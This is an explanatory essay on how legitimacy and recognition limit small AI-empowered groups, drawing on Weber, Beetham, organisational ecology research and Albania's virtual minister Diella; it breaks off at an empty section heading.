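# Legitimacy and recognition as limits on groups newly empowered by AI

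## What does it mean to recognise a group's authority?

Sociologists and many political scientists use "legitimacy" to mean the belief, among those who deal with an actor, that its position or commands are rightful. Recognition is the act or settled practice of treating the actor as holding a status, such as lawful government, official or credible firm. Artificial intelligence (AI) has made both a practical matter for very small groups. Suppose that twelve people with good AI systems can draft a country's laws, run a large company's back office and answer a million letters from the public, work that used to take a large organisation. Nobody has to obey the laws they draft, no customer has to sign a contract with their company, and people who read their replies, however polite and accurate, have not agreed to anything by doing so.

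### Power, authority and legitimacy

Much of the later work on the subject starts from Max Weber's *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1922). Weber, a German sociologist, defined power as the probability that one party to a relationship can carry out its will despite resistance, whether through money, weapons, skill, charm or anything else. He found this too broad to be useful, so he also defined a narrower concept, the probability that a particular group of people will obey a particular command. Authority is narrower still, because it is power that others obey because they think its holder is entitled to command.

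Weber gives the example of a big bank that forces other banks into a cartel. The bank has power over them, but that alone gives it no authority. It would have authority if its managers could give the other banks orders and supervise them, and the banks obeyed simply because they were orders, whatever they contained. In Weber's view, an employer does have authority over a worker, even though the worker freely agreed to the contract, because the employer's rules govern how the work is done. A newcomer (a small group that has recently gained large capabilities and has no established standing) could easily end up like the bank, with power but no authority. If every hospital in a country came to depend on a newcomer's software, the group could charge whatever it wanted, but it still could not order a nurse to change wards.

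Weber thought that power becomes authority partly through belief. People obey out of habit, for personal advantage, from affection or from ideals, but he considered even all of these together too unreliable to sustain a lasting system of command. Normally people also believe that the system is legitimate, and every system of authority tries to cultivate that belief, whether it claims to be legal, traditional or charismatic. Weber recognised that some people fake loyalty because it pays, and that others submit because they are weak and see no alternative. For his purposes, it was enough that people treated the claim to legitimacy as valid to a significant degree.

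A person can recognise a group's authority without believing that it is legitimate, or the reverse. A trader may consider a regime a gang of thieves and still fill in its customs forms. An exile may believe that a deposed king is the rightful ruler but still go to the republic's consulate for a passport.

Philosophers often use "legitimacy" to mean that an authority's power is justified. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) separates this normative concept from the descriptive one, which concerns what people believe about the authority. Joseph Raz, a philosopher of law whose theory the entry sets out, calls an authority effective if it gets people to act on the reasons it gives them. For Raz, its moral justification normally depends on whether people would act better on the reasons they already have by following its directives than by following their own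 judgement. A group whose AI gave excellent guidance might go some way towards passing that test even if nobody believed the group had a right to command.

The opposite mismatch, in which people accept power that isn't morally justified, is more familiar. Stone and Mittelstadt (2024), in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation*, cite Enron and Volkswagen, which the public regarded as upstanding companies until their misconduct came out. They rightly complain that writers on automated decision systems keep confusing public acceptance with moral permission. Still, to explain what stops a newcomer from ruling, we need to look at belief, because people act on their beliefs whether or not these are correct. Below, "legitimacy" without a qualifier therefore means the descriptive kind, which is about what people believe, and power that passes the moral test is called "morally justified". According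 to *Conceptualizing Legitimacy, Measuring Legitimating Beliefs* (Levi, Sacks and Tyler 2009), descriptive legitimacy implies that the population acquiesces in the exercise of power, but implies nothing about whether the power does any good.

### Obeying a ruler one thinks wrongful

Belief in an authority has two parts, which can conflict. Propriety is a person's own judgement that the authority is rightful, and validity is the person's belief that others accept it as binding. *Legitimacy as a Social Process* (Johnson, Dowd and Ridgeway, 2006) traces this distinction to Weber and to the sociologists Sanford Dornbusch and W. Richard Scott, who made it explicit in 1975. Validity draws on endorsement, which is support from a person's peers and from subordinates, and authorisation, which is support from people higher up. Morris Zelditch and Henry Walker later studied endorsement and authorisation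 as separate processes that can each produce compliance.

Suppose a committee seizes a town's government offices and demands a tax of 100 from each shop. One shopkeeper thinks the committee are usurpers. If most shops pay, the committee can afford enforcers, who will take 300 from anyone who refused. If most shops refuse, it will have no enforcers, and those who refused will lose nothing. Paying costs her 100 either way, while refusing costs her 300 × *p* on average, where *p* is the probability that most of the others pay. She therefore does better to pay if she thinks *p* is above one third, whatever her opinion of the committee. Game theorists call this a coordination game, in which each person's best choice depends on what that person expects the others to do. The other shopkeepers face the same choice, so they may all pay if each expects most of the others to pay, even if every one of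 them despises the committee.

Walker argues in *Legitimacy and Inequality* that validity leads people to comply from a sense of obligation, not to escape a penalty, so he would not accept the shopkeeper's payment as evidence of it. The town's registrar of births would be a purer case of validity. She also thinks the committee's rule is wrongful, and nobody has threatened her. But schools, banks and landlords have started to ask for certificates with the committee's stamp, so she uses it, because that is now how one registers a birth in this town. Both women obey because of what they expect from other people, but their motives differ, and counting tax receipts and birth certificates would not reveal the difference.

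This takes an old government almost no effort. Everyone remembers everyone else obeying it, so *p* starts high. No one remembers others obeying the twelve, so their *p* starts near zero, even among people who think their laws are rather good.

For a long time, experimenters struggled to find evidence that the approval of peers sustains an arrangement people dislike. In work that Bertram Raven and John French began, people obeyed a supervisor who had usurped the job about as much as one the group had elected. In *Legitimation, Endorsement and Compliance*, Walker, Thomas and Zelditch (1982) suspected that the supervisors' power to impose fines had hidden the effect, so they built an experiment without fines.

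The experimenters put 78 students in separate soundproofed rooms and told each that they were on a team of five, solving problems by written message. Every message had to go through a central member, "Orange", who was secretly working for the experimenters. After a practice problem, the experimenters announced a bonus of $1.25 per round for the first correct answer. Orange's position made it almost impossible for anyone else to win. The students disliked the bonus, rating their approval of it at an average of 1.91 on a five-point scale. Before the announcement, some students had received a fabricated memo reporting that all the other members highly approved of the communication system. Over ten rounds, the memo prevented or delayed about half of the attempts to change the system that would otherwise have occurred, a difference unlikely to be chance (*p* = 0.02).

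It is less certain why the memo worked. It may have kept up the students' own good opinion of the system, made them expect disapproval if they complained, or made a campaign for change look hopeless. The experimenters asked the women for their opinion twice, and among them the change in private opinion accounted for only about 29% of the effect. That leaves most of the effect to the other two explanations, but the estimate for those was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.10). The experiment is therefore decent evidence that apparent approval makes an unfair arrangement more stable, but weaker evidence that it does so without changing private opinion. Also, only a few dollars were at stake, and the students had no way to share their views with one another.

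People's ability to compare their views may matter a good deal. *Legitimacy Revisited* (Haack, Schilke and Zucker, 2020) uses "validity" for a perception that a whole group shares, and adds the term "consensus" for how far people's private judgements agree. An institution can look accepted while most people privately disagree, and the paper proposes that disclosing what people actually believe can set off sudden change. The argument is theoretical, though the paper includes designs for experiments to test it. The shopkeeper's sum shows how such a change could happen. If news lowers *p* from 0.4 to 0.3, she stops paying, even though her opinion of the committee hasn't changed.

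Endorsement and authorisation can conflict, and a newcomer may have to choose which to pursue. *Microlevel Judgments of Organizational Legitimacy* (Thaler, Sievert and colleagues, 2026) reports two survey experiments in Germany with 1,866 participants, who read about an organisation running either a public consultation or a COVID-19 testing and vaccination site. The scenarios varied who approved of the organisation, and participants rated how proper it was for the job. In one scenario, which the Journal of Management Studies' *Beyond Validity Cues* uses as its illustration, the regional health authority backs a private vaccination site while a residents' association objects.

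Support or opposition from ordinary people affected the ratings more than the views of authorities did. When the two conflicted, criticism from authorities outweighed strong popular support, but praise from authorities had no discernible effect. The best predictor of the ratings was whether participants thought that kind of organisation, public or private, should be doing the task. Participants were rating short written scenarios about local services, which is very different from obeying a disputed ruler. If the pattern carries over, though, official approval would gain the twelve little, while official criticism would hurt them. A private group offering to do the work of a state would also start at a disadvantage, because people would think it the wrong kind of organisation for the task, and it could not easily change that.

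### Four audiences

Four kinds of people and bodies decide whether a newcomer gets recognition, and a refusal costs something different in each case.

In markets, customers, investors and employees can grant a firm sales, credit and labour. If they do not take the firm seriously, it has to offer discounts, prepayment or guarantees, and they may still refuse to deal with it. Their acceptance does not depend only on technical quality. Johnson and colleagues describe research by Scott in which government funding and professional accreditation made hospitals more likely to survive, even after allowing for the hospitals' performance.

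People can choose to comply with a ruler without being supervised. When they withhold that compliance, the ruler has to obtain it in other ways. Levi and colleagues point out that governments that rule mainly by coercion spend enormous resources on monitoring people, rewarding obedience and punishing violations. AI might reduce the resources needed for monitoring, and some people argue that it could remove the need for human cooperation altogether.

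Officials are the judges, soldiers, tax inspectors and registrars who carry out commands, and a decree has no effect without them. Weber thought that commanding any considerable number of people normally requires a staff. His example was a Bedouin chief who takes a levy from passing caravans. The merchants don't have to believe in the chief's authority, but he needs followers to make them pay. Weber added that a ruler with loyal guards and helpless subjects can drop even the pretence of legitimacy towards the subjects. The guards still need some reason to obey, and he considered pure material interest an unstable one.

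Foreign states can offer a group treaties, embassies, a voice in international organisations and access to its country's property abroad. A group they refuse to recognise may control the capital and still be unable to borrow in the country's name or draw on its reserves. Foreign recognition therefore matters a great deal to a group that wants to govern, but hardly at all to one that only wants to sell software.

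Each audience also watches the others. A bank lends to a new authority more readily if it expects the courts to enforce the loan, and the courts' judgments are more effective if the police will act on them. One audience's acceptance or refusal can therefore lead others to do the same.

### Two rival answers

One view is that the twelve could use their skill and output to manufacture the recognition they lack, through persuasion. Validity is a belief about other people's beliefs, and Johnson and colleagues hold that legitimacy depends on apparent consensus, which need not be actual. The memo in the experiment by Walker and colleagues was forged, and it worked. A group that can answer a million letters can also write a million in its own support, or argue its case better than anybody else. On this view, a lack of recognition only delays a newcomer that is capable enough.

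The other answer is that recognition depends on how a decision was made, on a group's record of past conduct, and on how many real people stand behind a claim. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the political theorist David Beetham argued against Weber that power is legitimate when it "can be justified in terms of their beliefs", meaning the beliefs of the people subject to it. A newcomer would then have to meet standards that its audiences already hold, such as an election, an accreditation or ten years of keeping its promises, and clever argument would not be a substitute.

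The two answers lead to different expectations. If persuasion is enough, newcomers with better messages should win customers, obedience and office without the usual credentials, and fabricated support should be roughly as effective as real support. If recognition depends on procedures, history and number of supporters, audiences should respond to changes in these even when the message stays the same, and a newcomer's position should weaken once people find out how few supporters it really has. The answer could also differ by audience, since a customer choosing software risks much less than a soldier choosing whom to obey.

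## Which of Weber's three kinds of authority could an AI-empowered newcomer claim?

Weber thought that rulers claim obedience on three main grounds: long custom, one person's extraordinary gifts, and rules that put somebody in office. He sketched them in the lecture *Politics as a Vocation* and worked them out in the unfinished book *Economy and Society*, partly translated as *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization*. Real governments mix the three. A constitutional king holds the throne by custom and signs laws because the constitution requires it. Still, each ground has different requirements, so we can take them in turn for the twelve people with good AI systems.

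### Custom, gifts and rules

Traditional authority depends on a belief that old customs are sacred and that whoever holds a position under them may command. Weber called it the authority of the "eternal yesterday". Subjects owe personal loyalty to the patriarch or prince, and his staff are relatives, household servants, favourites or vassals. The same customs limit his power. If he violates them, his subjects may revolt, but they usually want a new prince who respects the customs, so the system survives.

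Charismatic authority depends on devotion to a particular person, such as a prophet, a war hero or a great demagogue, whom followers believe to have exceptional gifts. The leader's staff are disciples chosen for their zeal, with no fixed duties, salary or career. This authority is fragile because the leader has to keep proving these gifts. Weber's example was the Chinese emperor, who had to do public penance for floods, droughts and defeats and could lose his throne over them, since they suggested that heaven had abandoned him.

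Under legal-rational authority, people obey an official because properly enacted rules gave that person an office, and only within the limits of that office. A tax inspector can demand a shop's accounts but can't tell the owner whom to marry. Sager and Rosser (2021), in *Weberian Bureaucracy*, describe the staff in Weber's model as a hierarchy of professional, disciplined public servants who follow rules, treat cases impersonally and are appointed on merit. This authority weakens when people stop believing that its rules came from a proper source, or see that officials no longer follow them.

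### Why the staff's belief matters most

Weber gives the reasoning behind his example of the ruler with loyal guards in *Politics as a Vocation*. He argues that organised rule needs continuous administration, so a ruler must control both an executive staff and the material means of administering and using force. The staff are few, they know one another, and they hold the keys, the files and the guns. A treasurer who stops believing in the ruler can hold up everybody's taxes, whereas a shopkeeper can dodge only her own. Weber also thought that the staff's reason for obeying shapes the whole system of rule, since disciples, vassals and salaried officials work in very different ways.

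Weber thought material reward and social honour, as well as belief, held a staff together. He considered the fear of losing that reward and honour decisive for the staff's solidarity with the ruler. In a passage that circulates as *Max Weber on Bureaucracy* (1922), he adds that a bureaucracy tries to give its officials a secure position, orderly promotion and provision for old age, and protects them from a superior's whims. A newcomer may well be able to pay more than a ministry, but would find it harder to offer a pension that officials expect to collect in thirty years, or a title that other people respect.

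Software that drafts laws, keeps accounts and answers letters does not have to believe in the ruler, so the twelve would not depend on the clerks it replaced. They would still depend on people outside the group, such as the judge who enforces a contract, the bank officer who releases the money and the police officer who evicts a tenant. If machines could also guard buildings and make arrests, much of Weber's argument would fail, because far fewer people would be needed to carry out an order. Without such machines, AI reduces the staff a newcomer has to employ much more than the number of officials whose cooperation the newcomer needs.

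### Can the twelve claim tradition or charisma?

Traditional authority is the easiest to rule out, because the twelve have no customary claim to rule. Weber observed that people in traditional societies often present a new rule as an old one that someone has just rediscovered, and an AI system could search a national archive for useful precedents in an afternoon. But a precedent only helps someone who already holds a place in the tradition, as a document showing that the prince may levy a harbour toll helps the prince. The twelve could work through him, as advisers do, but people would then be obeying the prince, and he could dismiss the twelve.

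Charisma is the only one of the three that a newcomer can claim at the outset. If the group's AI designed a cheap treatment for a disease that was killing a province's cattle, and farmers saw their animals recover, the group would come quite close to what Weber had in mind. He thought that the original proof of charisma was always a miracle, and that followers would drift away from a leader who brought them no benefit.

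Whether the farmers take the treatment as proof of the leader's gift depends on whom they credit. If they attribute its success to an excellent AI model, any rival with a similar model can do the same. The leader keeps the credit only while nobody else has such a system, or while people believe that nobody else could get such results from it. Competitors tend to erode both advantages. Gratitude is also much weaker than obedience. A farmer can be delighted with the treatment and buy it every year without accepting that its makers should set his taxes, whereas Weber's charismatic follower feels a duty to acknowledge the leader.

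A water company that has a bad year keeps its licence, even if its customers complain to the regulator. A leader whose claim to authority rests entirely on an exceptional gift has no licence to fall back on, so the next cattle disease without a cure counts directly against that claim. AI might let the group perform miracles more reliably than a prophet could, because it can run the same system again tomorrow. But I expect steady success to weaken the group's authority too, because people who get a cure every time come to see cures as a routine service, like electricity, and don't feel they owe the supplier obedience.

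Weber thought that charisma could last only by turning into something else, a process he called routinisation. The disciples want regular incomes and positions their families can count on, and the leader eventually dies. Followers may then look for a successor who shows the right signs, consult an oracle, accept the person the leader or the staff named, or treat charisma as hereditary. They may also come to believe that a ceremony can pass charisma to whoever holds an office, as with a priest whose blessing is valid regardless of his character. Weber warned that the change rarely goes smoothly, because people remember the founder's personal claims and set them against those of the office or the bloodline.

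Unlike a prophet, the founder of an AI-empowered group can hand a successor the system that produced the results. But the founder's admirers may not transfer their devotion to the successor, and the disciples might fight over who controls the system instead of who has the gift. A successful transition also ends in custom or in rules, so the group would still need either time for customs to form or a recognised procedure for making rules. Charisma could give it a few years to establish one or the other.

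### Rules that somebody else wrote

Weber held that legal rules can be agreed on by the people concerned or imposed by an authority whom people already consider legitimate. The twelve can found a company, a club or an online community, write its constitution, and hold legal authority over everyone who agrees to it by joining. People who never joined have not agreed to anything, and the twelve could impose rules on them only if they already had the authority they are trying to obtain.

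Everyone else needs someone with standing to confer authority on them, through an election, an appointment or a contract. Newcomers have managed this. Team Mirai, a small Japanese party, won seats in parliament, and Nepal's president appointed an interim prime minister whom protesters had favoured in a poll on the chat platform Discord. But conferred authority is limited. If a ministry hires the twelve to run its tax software, they have only the authority the contract gives them.

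Legal authority is still the most valuable kind to have. Weber noticed that a bureaucracy, once built, will work for almost anybody who controls the top of it, and that even an occupying army needs to replace only the leading officials. A newcomer who lawfully becomes a minister inherits the obedience of thousands of people who had never heard of her. That makes a ministerial title an obvious one to seek for an AI system, and in 2025 one government announced that it had given an AI system such a title.

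### Albania's virtual minister

Diella began in January 2025 as a virtual assistant on e-Albania, the portal where Albanians obtain official documents. In a description reproduced in Java News' *Padia e PD kundër ministres Diella, Gjykata Kushtetuese tërhiqet për vendim*, the government counts 972,000 interactions by September of that year and calls Diella the Minister of State for Artificial Intelligence. According to Reporter.gr's *Ράμα*, Prime Minister Edi Rama announced that Diella would manage and award all public tenders and free them entirely of corruption, though the government gave no details of human oversight.

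The AI minister's presentation borrowed from each of Weber's types. Ta Nea's *Δικαστικές περιπέτειες για την πρώτη AI υπουργό* (2026) recounts that the avatar wore traditional Albanian dress and had the face and voice of a popular actress, Anila Bisha. Rama told an interviewer that technology has no friends, accepts no coffee and fears no reprisals, which he thought a great asset in "a country of cousins". That could be heard as a claim to an exceptional gift, or as a promise of the impersonal treatment that Weber expected from a good bureaucracy. Two presidential decrees of September 2025 supplied the legal element.

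Thirty-nine members of parliament from the opposition Democratic Party challenged the decrees in the Constitutional Court. They argued that only parliament could create a structure of ministerial rank, according to NOA's *Kushtetuesja çon 'Diellën' në seancë plenare* (2025). The court rejected the challenge on 8 October 2026, which left the decrees in force, according to Albanian Daily News' *Albania's Constitutional Court Rejects Opposition Bid to Overturn 'Diella' Appointment* (2026). The court's reasons, published on 9 November, show that the ruling was less of a victory for Diella than it seemed.

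Radio Nacional's *Rrëzimi i kërkesës për shfuqizimin e "Diellës", Kushtetuesja zbardh vendimin* (2026) sets out the Constitutional Court's reasons for rejecting the request to repeal the decrees on Diella. The decrees gave the prime minister responsibility for setting up and operating the virtual minister. They addressed one named office-holder and laid down no general rules, so the court held that it could not review them in the way the opposition wanted. It also found that the decrees had not appointed Diella to the Council of Ministers. In the court's view, Diella is a platform for processing procurement data, without legal personality or the capacity to act independently. *Kushtetuesja rrëzon kërkesën për shfuqizimin e dekreteve për ministren virtuale* (2026) quotes the judges as finding that Diella isn't a ministry either, since it has no organisational structure, assets of its own or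 separate legal responsibility. The rules on who may become a minister therefore did not apply to it.

So the government kept its decrees because, legally, they had not made a minister. Two judges, Marsida Xhaferllari and Asim Vokshi, dissented and would have struck the provisions down as unconstitutional. A third agreed with the result but thought the majority should have stopped once it found that the decrees contained no general rules. The majority had also said, among other things, that using AI cannot create, expand, transfer or replace a public power, and that responsibility always stays with the official or body to whom the law gave it. The court did not need these remarks to decide the case, but they are a very clear statement of the legal-rational position.

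Such a system can still have influence. If it ranks the bids for a road and officials nearly always sign the contract with the top bidder, whoever chooses the criteria has a great deal of power over who builds Albania's roads. But a losing bidder complains to the body that signed the contract. In Weber's terms, the people who design the system have power without authority, like the bank with its cartel.

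Diella probably lacked even that much influence. In *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*, Pérez (2026) found that after a year it had no ministry, staff or budget, and that its part in awarding tenders remained unclear. Pérez also reported that nobody was legally responsible for it, which is hard to reconcile with decrees that name the prime minister. An expert quoted in ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026) described Diella as a standard electronic service to which the government had given a face and a name.

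Diella's reputation for incorruptibility has also suffered. Prosecutors are investigating the state agency that developed it over alleged bid-rigging. 24 Orë's *OCCRP* (2026), a summary of work by the Organized Crime and Corruption Reporting Project, states that Diella's own development is not among the suspect tenders and that no court has convicted anyone. But software that can't take bribes is still only as trustworthy as the people who build and instruct it. Bisha is suing for €1 million, saying she licensed her likeness for the e-Albania assistant but never for a minister. A Tirana court refused to suspend Diella immediately but let Bisha's case go ahead. By September 2026, when Rama described the project to the UN General Assembly, he was calling Diella an "instrument" of artificial intelligence, according to Zëri's *Rama* (2026), which is much closer to the court's view than to his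 original announcement.

### Two parties with AI leaders

The other well-known AI figureheads never came close to holding public office. Path to Rebirth, a small Japanese party, lost every contest it entered in the Tokyo assembly and upper house elections of 2025, and its founder, Shinji Ishimaru, stepped down. The party then announced that an AI would lead it. Koki Okumura, a doctoral student who had won the competition to succeed Ishimaru, said he would act as the AI's assistant. He expected it to handle matters such as sharing resources among members, without dictating their political activities. This is legal authority, but of a kind that any small group can create for itself. It covers only the members' internal business, and it depends on Okumura, who won the post and could presumably take it back.

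Denmark's Synthetic Party, which the artists' collective Computer Lars and the MindFuture foundation set up in 2022, was closer to an art project. Its figurehead was a chatbot called Leader Lars, but humans ran the party and spoke for it throughout. Its programme drew on the writings of fringe parties, and it hoped to represent the roughly one in five Danes who don't vote. A new party in Denmark needs declarations of support from about 20,000 voters to stand in a general election. The Synthetic Party fell far short in 2022 and stayed off the ballot, because too few of the hundreds of thousands of people it claimed to speak for signed a declaration.

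### Is belief enough?

David Beetham would count a signature on such a form as part of legitimacy itself. In *The Legitimation of Power* (1991), he objects that Weber reduces legitimacy to belief and so ignores where the belief comes from. If legitimacy is only belief, a ruler who can produce that belief has produced legitimacy, and a government that is losing its legitimacy only needs better public relations. Beetham sets three conditions instead. The holder must have acquired and used power according to the rules, the rules must be justifiable by beliefs that rulers and ruled share, and the ruled must have expressed consent through acts such as voting or swearing an oath.

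Power can fail each condition separately. GSDRC's *Alternative understandings of legitimacy*, a guide from a governance research centre, lists Beetham's names for the failures: illegitimacy when someone breaks the rules, a legitimacy deficit when shared beliefs don't support the rules, and delegitimation when people withdraw their consent. Checking each condition is more informative than asking whether Albanians believe in Diella. The opposition alleged a breach of the rules. Voters had consented to Rama's government by electing his Socialists, but nobody had voted for a virtual minister. The rules may also lack support in shared beliefs, because many people probably think a minister should be someone whom parliament can question and a court can punish, and better software would not change that.

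The collapse of communist rule in eastern Europe is the obvious historical case for Beetham, whose *Legitimation of Power* came out two years later. *Studiet av kommunistisk regimlegitimitet*, a Swedish review of research on communist regimes, says the collapse shocked most social scientists because it took neither a war nor much bloodshed. The regimes had offices, police and years of outward obedience. On Beetham's account, their weakness was visible beforehand, because few people could justify the rules by their own values and elections expressed no real consent.

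A defender of Weber can accept all of this and still say that authority depends on belief. A breach of the rules changes what people do only if they think it is a breach. Albania's judges read the same constitution but disagreed about two decrees, which stayed in force because of what the majority believed. The students in the experiment by Walker and colleagues likewise acted on a forged memo. To predict whether a clerk will stamp a form tomorrow, we want to know what she believes, including about her colleagues.

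I find this reply convincing about tomorrow but less so about the next ten years. We also can't observe the clerk's belief directly, and if we infer it from her stamping the form, we can't then use it to explain why she stamps it. (Some scholars conclude that legitimacy explains very little about obedience.) Beetham's conditions are partly visible from outside. Anyone can check whether an appointment followed the rules or count the declarations a party has collected, and these facts may indicate which beliefs are likely to survive bad news. If a newcomer broke the known rules, offended widely shared values and obtained no real consent, but still persuaded officials to keep obeying it for years, its rule would be legitimate by Weber's definition but not by Beetham's.

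## Why do customers, investors and employees hesitate over new organisations?

A new organisation that only wants to sell something needs much less from other people than one that wants to rule. But even if the twelve only sell payroll software, hospitals may delay signing, banks may ask for collateral and good engineers may stay in their old jobs, partly because young organisations close more often than older ones. Sociologists call this higher risk the liability of newness. Arthur Stinchcombe, who coined the phrase, gave four reasons for it in *Social structure and organizations* (1965, reprinted in 2000).

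### Stinchcombe's four reasons

People in a new organisation have to learn jobs that nobody there has done before. In an old hospital, a retiring payroll manager can show her successor whose overtime always goes wrong, but in a new one there is nobody to ask. The organisation also has to invent the jobs, decide who answers to whom and settle what to reward. Until these arrangements work, people lose time, quarrel and make mistakes. Many of the staff are strangers who don't yet know whom to trust. A new organisation also has no regular customers, while its competitors have customers who already know them. *Theory and Research in Organizational Ecology* (Singh and Lumsden, 1990), a review of research on the births and deaths of organisations, lists the failure to win business from an established competitor among the key causes of early death.

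AI probably helps most with the jobs that people have not yet learned. The twelve can ask a model how a payroll department normally works, and they have fewer jobs to teach because software does many of them. A model can also draft a procedure for every task in an afternoon, which makes inventing jobs quicker. But some jobs will be new to everyone, such as taking responsibility for a tax calculation that no person checked. Stinchcombe thought new types of organisation had the hardest time.

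A group of twelve can also avoid hiring many strangers, though this may not help as much as expected. *"The Liability of Newness" Revisited* (Yang and Aldrich, 2017) followed American start-ups and found no clear advantage for founders who had worked together before, or for co-owners who all lived in one household. AI helps least with the lack of customers. It can find a thousand hospitals and write each of them a good letter, but none of those hospitals has dealt with the group before.

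The sociologists Michael Hannan and John Freeman, whose work Singh and Lumsden review, added that modern societies favour organisations that perform reliably and can account for what they did. Both abilities depend on an organisation doing things the same way from year to year, which normally gets easier with age. Software may let a young firm treat its first customer and its thousandth identically, but a hospital customer still has to judge whether the firm will be there next year to explain a mistake.

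### The cost of dealing with a young firm

In *The Liability of Newness* (1983), Freeman, Glenn Carroll and Hannan modelled the risk with a death rate that falls as an organisation ages:

h(t) = a + b·exp(−ct)

Here t is the organisation's age in years, and h(t) is the rate at which organisations of that age are closing. The constant a is the risk that remains however old the organisation gets, b is the extra risk at founding, and c sets how fast the extra risk fades. With invented values of a = 0.05, b = 0.15 and c = 0.5, the yearly rate at founding is 0.05 + 0.15 = 0.20. After four years, exp(−2) is about 0.135, so the rate is 0.05 + 0.15 × 0.135, or about 0.07. With the rate falling this way, about 63% of the organisations survive the first four years, compared with about 45% if it had stayed at 0.20.

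Given the same numbers, a sensible customer might turn down a better product. Suppose the twelve's software would save a hospital 20,000 a year, but the hospital would lose 200,000 if the firm closed during the year. Under this model, a new firm has about a 15% chance of closing in its first year, so the hospital's expected loss is about 31,000 and it should refuse. In the firm's fifth year, the chance is about 6% and the expected loss is about 13,000, so the hospital should buy, even if the software hasn't changed.

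A bank that needs a 5% return, and would lose the whole loan if the firm closed, would have to charge about 24% interest in the first year and about 12% in the fifth. An engineer with a mortgage can make a similar calculation about the salary she would need. The twelve could compensate for the risk by offering customers a discount, lenders a high interest rate or employees generous pay, so being new works rather like a tax on everything they buy and sell.

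However, the death rate in a group of organisations can fall with age even if none of them becomes safer. If 50 good firms each have a 5% chance of closing each year and 50 bad firms each have a 40% chance, 22.5% of all the firms can be expected to close in the first year. By the fourth year most of the bad firms have gone, and only about 12% of the remaining firms close, although no firm has improved. Researchers therefore have to check whether organisations become safer as they age or the weaker ones simply close first. Singh and Lumsden report that Hannan allowed for such hidden differences in 1988 and still found that death rates fell with age. They thought most of the evidence supported a liability of newness, but noted that the pattern varied between populations of organisations.

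Which explanation is right hardly matters to the hospital, because if it can't tell a good new firm from a bad one, it has to treat both as having a 22.5% chance of closing. It matters a great deal to the twelve, because if they are already good, they need a way to show it.

### Adolescence and smallness

Some researchers found that the death rate of new organisations is low at first, rises for a while and then declines. They called this the liability of adolescence. On this account, a new organisation can survive at first on its founders' savings and goodwill, and its risk of failure rises when these run out. A group with 120,000 in the bank that spends 20,000 a month will run out of money in six months. If AI cuts its spending to 5,000 a month, it has two years to find customers.

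Yang and Aldrich suspected that the honeymoon appeared because earlier researchers had started counting too late. Most of them took their firms from official registers, which leave out ventures that fail before registering. Yang and Aldrich used a survey that screened 31,845 American adults in 2005 to find people starting a business, then interviewed the founders every year until 2011. Among 1,030 ventures, the death rate started at 0.031 a month and fell steadily to about half that by the 40th month, without any honeymoon. Almost half of the ventures closed during the study. An earlier study of firms registered with Munich's Chamber of Commerce had found a peak death rate of only 0.018.

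This is good evidence that the earliest months are the most dangerous, at least for American start-ups in those years. It doesn't rule out a honeymoon after firms register, and most hospitals would not meet the twelve before they had registered.

Being small is a separate handicap, though it is hard to distinguish from being new because most new organisations are small. Singh and Lumsden, drawing on Howard Aldrich and Ellen Auster, list several reasons. Small firms have more trouble raising capital, and dealing with several levels of government takes up more of their effort. American tax law gave their owners reasons to sell to large firms. Small firms also struggle to compete for employees, because they can't offer the long-term security and internal careers that people expect from a large employer.

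An ordinary firm that succeeds usually grows, but the twelve might choose to stay small. AI could fill in their government forms and may reduce their need for capital, but it wouldn't give an ambitious engineer anywhere to be promoted to, and a customer may worry about what happens if three of the twelve leave. It is also unclear how outsiders would judge the firm's size. A bank that looks at sales may treat it as large, while a buyer who asks how many people answer the phone at night may not.

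Very small firms are not new. The ventures Yang and Aldrich studied had 1.73 owners on average, and more than half had only one. But these founders worked before generative AI, so the figures show what small teams faced when they had to do nearly all the work themselves or pay someone else to do it.

### Outside acceptance or inner competence?

Better tools should save many new organisations if they fail mainly because they are badly run, but will do much less if they fail mainly because outsiders don't accept them. Singh, Tucker and House (1986), in *Organizational Legitimacy and the Liability of Newness*, compared the two explanations among voluntary social service organisations in Toronto. A related study, Tucker, Singh and Meinhard's *Organizational Form, Population Dynamics, and Institutional Change* (1990), counted 451 such organisations founded there between 1970 and 1982, enough for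 this kind of statistical comparison.

Singh and colleagues used three measures of outside acceptance: a listing in the community directory, a charitable registration number and a large board at founding. Each was associated with significantly lower death rates. They also looked at changes inside the organisations. Most made no difference, but organisations were less likely to die after a change of chief executive.

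These results favour the outside explanation, but perhaps less strongly than they seem to. Better-run organisations may find it easier to get a registration number or attract a large board. A charitable number can also help with fundraising through the tax system, regardless of what people think of the charity. Internal changes are a poor measure of competence, because a well-run organisation may need few of them. Outsiders also find it hard to judge how well a counselling service works, so they may rely on registrations more than someone buying a machine would.

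Yang and Aldrich measured something closer to competence. For each venture, they recorded monthly whether the founders had written a plan, signed an ownership agreement, or retained an accountant or a lawyer. They also recorded whether the venture had joined a trade association, registered with a government agency or obtained a listing with the credit-reporting firm Dun & Bradstreet. The table shows the difference in death rate associated with each step, controlling for the other steps and the venture's financial performance. The percentages are calculated from their reported coefficients.

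| Step | Difference in death rate | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Signed an ownership agreement | 43% lower | Yes |
| Joined a trade association | 31% lower | Yes |
| Retained an accountant | 28% lower | Yes |
| Retained a lawyer | 25% lower | Yes |
| Wrote a business plan | 23% lower | Yes |
| Registered with a government agency | 15% lower | No |

The Dun & Bradstreet listing had no significant effect either. Yang and Aldrich suggest that customers and creditors may see such a rating only after they start dealing with the firm. Both kinds of step seem to matter, and the trade association is the only clear sign of outside acceptance on the list. An accountant could count as either kind, since she keeps the books in order and her name may also reassure a lender.

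Founders' years in management and earlier start-ups did not reduce the risk, but ten years' work in the same industry cut it by about 20%. An initial $5,000 reduced the risk by 36%, and $10,000 reduced it by only 39%. This effect disappeared once the model included later investment. A newcomer that gets general management skill and low costs from AI may therefore be getting things that did little to protect these ventures. Knowledge of a particular industry is more valuable, and AI can supply some of it, but ten years' work in hospitals, for example, also gives a person contacts there.

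These steps were not assigned at random, and founders who believed in their venture were probably more willing to pay a lawyer. Ventures with at least one owner working on them full time were about 25% less likely to shut down, but this difference was no longer significant once Yang and Aldrich accounted for the individual steps. They interpret this as a sign that commitment helps ventures survive by leading founders to take the steps. If so, a plan and an ownership agreement that a model produces in ten minutes might protect a firm less, because they no longer show that anyone has worked hard on the firm.

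### Winning races in public

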